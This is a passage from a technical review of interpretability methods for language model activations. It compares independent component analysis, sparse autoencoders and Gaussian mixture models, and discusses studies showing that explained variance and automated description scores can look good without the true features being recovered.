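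The covariance matrix of a 100-dimensional layer cannot determine 3,200 feature directions, because specifying the directions takes 316,800 numbers and the matrix has only 5,050 distinct entries.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) gets around the rotation problem by assuming that features vary independently and don't follow a Gaussian distribution. It whitens the activations, then looks for the rotation that makes every coordinate as non-Gaussian as possible.

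This works because a mixture of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent, with variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis κ, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0. The mixture s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ has an excess kurtosis of

κ(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ).

The mixture's excess kurtosis is κ when θ is 0° or 90°, where only one variable is present, and κ/2 at 45°, where the two are mixed equally. Rare features are especially easy to notice. For example, a binary feature that is on for one token in 100 has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

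If the features are Gaussian, the method cannot recover their directions. The density of two whitened Gaussian variables is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. Any rotation therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, along with its statistics of every order.

ICA also can't return more components than there are dimensions, so it would find at most two directions for the three vectors above. Its result also depends on assuming that the features are independent. Along the two diagonals, the coordinates of the four vectors are always 0.71 or −0.71, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. ICA would therefore return two independent features, one on each diagonal. But the same activations could come from four features along the axes, with exactly one active at a time. Because the activations are identical under both descriptions,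 their statistics of every order are too.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that few features are active at once, not that they are independent. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, z = ReLU(Wx + b), which typically has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x. A decoder then multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

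‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j,

where λ sets the penalty for using features.

The three vectors show how this penalty can determine the orientation. If the learned directions are the vectors themselves, a single feature with strength 1 reconstructs each activation exactly. Turning the directions by 60° leaves the covariance unchanged and still allows exact reconstruction, but each activation then needs two features with strength 1, which doubles the penalty.

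Training an SAE on the four vectors would favor four features along the axes over features along the diagonals, because the total strength is 1 with the axes and 1.41 with the diagonals. The SAE and ICA would find different features in the same data because their assumptions differ.

### Comparing ICA with sparse autoencoders

Most research on language models has favoured SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, tested whether ICA could find useful directions with less computation than SAEs in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They took a million activations from each layer while the models processed text from Pile-10k, a sample of a large text collection. Some tokens have extremely large activations, so they rescaled every activation to length 1 before whitening. If ICA failed to converge for a layer, they halved the number of components and tried again.

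The ICA directions had much higher excess kurtosis than random ones, which is expected because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The directions of publicly available SAEs also had higher kurtosis than random ones, and this is more informative because SAE training doesn't directly optimize for kurtosis.

Liu and Han then sampled 150 ICA components at random, and annotators could describe 142 of them, 127 with high confidence. They tested the descriptions on matched sentences. A component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon but only 0.2 on a similar sentence about leaving before dinner. A second expert fully supported 121 of the 127 confident labels. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show how many random directions would also have received convincing labels.

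The comparison with SAEs used two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks:

- **Sparse probing:** A linear classifier tries to identify a property of a text, such as its news category, from a few selected components. ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently better than principal components.
- **Targeted perturbation:** The experimenter removes the components most associated with one category and measures whether classifiers for that category suffer more than classifiers for others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the experimenter removed few components, but SAEs caught up or overtook it as the number grew. Liu and Han caution that this test can be sensitive to its settings.

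ICA's advantage over principal components is the best evidence here that covariance leaves out useful information. Both methods return a limited set of directions, but principal components depend only on covariance, while ICA uses higher-order statistics to choose a rotation.

ICA and the SAEs found related but different directions. For most ICA components, the closest SAE direction was only moderately similar. For example, one GPT-2 component responded to the word "after", and its cosine similarity with the closest SAE direction was 0.44. That SAE feature was still the most active one on the component's top example.

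Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to become active, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Searching for non-Gaussian directions may therefore favour features that respond to words and short phrases over those that depend on a whole passage.

### What low-order statistics can explain

Low-order statistics can still explain a good deal about how models represent words, if the variables are words instead of activations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words appear near each other. They show that the embeddings depend on a score for every pair of words,

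M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j appear close together and P_i is the frequency of word i. The score is positive if two words appear together more often than chance would predict. In the simplest case, the dot product of two words' embeddings equals their score.

A made-up example with the four seasons shows how this produces a shape. Suppose a season's score is 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. If these scores are the dot products of unit vectors, neighboring seasons must be 90° apart, so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

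Karkada and colleagues prove that if the score for two months depends only on the time between them, the principal components of the months' embeddings are sine and cosine waves over the year, which put the months on a closed loop. Historical years don't repeat, so they form a rippling curve instead, and a linear readout can recover the year from it. The predicted shapes closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

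The loop remained at moderate embedding sizes even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the time of year. "Snow" and "beach", for example, could help place January and July on opposite sides of the loop even if those two months never appeared together.

This is good evidence that word-pair statistics shape a model's representations, though the proofs cover word embeddings, not large language models. It is consistent with the rotation argument, because dot products determine a set of vectors only up to rotation or reflection. The theory predicts that the months form a loop, but not which directions in a layer the loop occupies.

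Low-order statistics of activations also become more informative if researchers compute them separately in different regions of activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, described the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B as a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussians:

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ).

Here π_k is the share of activations in region k, μ_k is their mean, W_k has ten columns that describe how they vary together, and Ψ describes independent noise. The method could put one region at each of the three vectors, and the regional means alone would then separate them.

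Within each region, W_k is still determined only up to a rotation, since (W_k Q)(W_k Q)ᵀ = W_k W_kᵀ for any orthogonal Q. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the ten columns of W_k together instead of treating each as a feature.

One evaluation tested how well different methods isolate the part of an activation that controls a particular answer, such as which continent a city is in. Each method's score is the percentage of cases in which changing that part had the intended effect.

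| Model | What the answer depends on | Principal components | SAE | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemma | Position of a multiple-choice answer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
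| Llama | Position of a multiple-choice answer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

The mixture did better than the SAEs in all eight comparisons, and ordinary principal components, which use only the overall covariance, did better in four. For continents, languages and countries in Gemma, the means of the mixture's regions were enough on their own. For multiple-choice answers, using only the means lowered the score from 80% to 39%, so variation within regions mattered too.

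The mixture also did better than the SAEs at steering, which means changing activations so that the model writes about a chosen topic. It roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, apart from one layer. But the mixture moved activations towards a regional mean, while the SAE added a direction, so the difference may not come entirely from what each method had learned. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either method.

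A mixture is less suitable if many features combine freely. With 3,200 features, giving each of the more than five million possible pairs its own region would be impractical.

### Good scores without the right features

SAEs are often judged by how much of the variance in activations they explain, but much simpler summaries can score well. In informal tests on a small language model, k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the mean of its cluster, explained about as much variance as basic SAEs, though less than better SAEs.

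A test with known features shows more directly why explained variance is a poor guide. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each set to the correct number of features and average number active.

When every feature was equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, in one case only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which always uses a fixed number of features, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

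Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, keeping some parts of the SAEs random or nearly random. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on how easily a language model could describe its features (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on changing facts in the model's answers (0.73 compared with 0.72).

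This restriction still leaves room for learning, because a similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37°. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that was initially perpendicular to it. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed completely random did noticeably worse, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. They also explained less variance, 58% compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE in one comparison. Some learning of the directions therefore does improve benchmark results, but a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

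In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each SAE feature from examples, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models.

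Features of a random network can be easy to describe because the network still responds to each word consistently. A feature that responds only to "after" has an obvious description even if the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

A different measurement did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random networks they mostly kept responding to one or a few. SAEs can therefore detect structure that training creates, but the usual description scores don't measure it well. The same concern applies to ICA components for single words, since Liu and Han report no comparison with a randomised model.

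### Averages over a whole text

Most methods in this section treat the tokens of a text as a collection of separate activations, which hides changes across the text. Pooled statistics of any order have the same limitation here as they did with the striped and halved patterns in the first section.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that language model activations change over the course of a text. In two language models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at a given position grew steadily with the position. Correlations between tokens depended on where the tokens were in the text as well as how far apart they were. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance.

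They also prove that standard SAE training corresponds to assuming that features at different tokens are independent and have the same distribution. This means assuming that the typical number of active features stays constant, although later tokens may need more. An SAE can still produce correlated features, but its training does not encourage the use of context.

Their alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and assumes independence only for the new part. The predictable part tracked the events of a story and the correct reading of ambiguous sentences better than existing SAEs did. Like Berger and Memisevic's shifted matrices for textures, this method uses relations between positions that pooled statistics omit.

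### When the features don't form a dictionary

SAEs also assume that a model's features form a dictionary, so that each activation is the sum of its active features, each multiplied by its strength. This doesn't follow from the idea that each feature has a direction, because a model could use two overlapping sets of features for the same activation.

Suppose one axis of a plane represents an animal's size and the other its furriness, and a bear has the activation (4, 3). One part of the model reads the size, 4, to decide whether the animal fits through a door. Another looks up facts about bears by reading the activation along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which gives 5. Size, furriness and "bear" are all features that the model uses, with strengths 4, 3 and 5. But adding up all three gives

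4(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) + 5(0.8, 0.6) = (8, 6),

which is twice the activation. Halving every strength gives the right total, but then none of the strengths match the values that the model reads.

A researcher could reasonably keep only size and furriness as features and treat "bear" as a combination of them when the space has two dimensions, but a real model might represent a thousand animals with fifty attributes. Looking up facts about bears would then seem to depend on fifty separate features if the dictionary contained only attributes, while checking an animal's size would seem to depend on a thousand if it contained only animals.

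Nobody knows how common such overlaps are in real models, but there is no obvious reason for different parts of a model to use the same set of features. The activations alone fit either dictionary equally well, so finding both sets would require examining the weights to see which directions later layers read.
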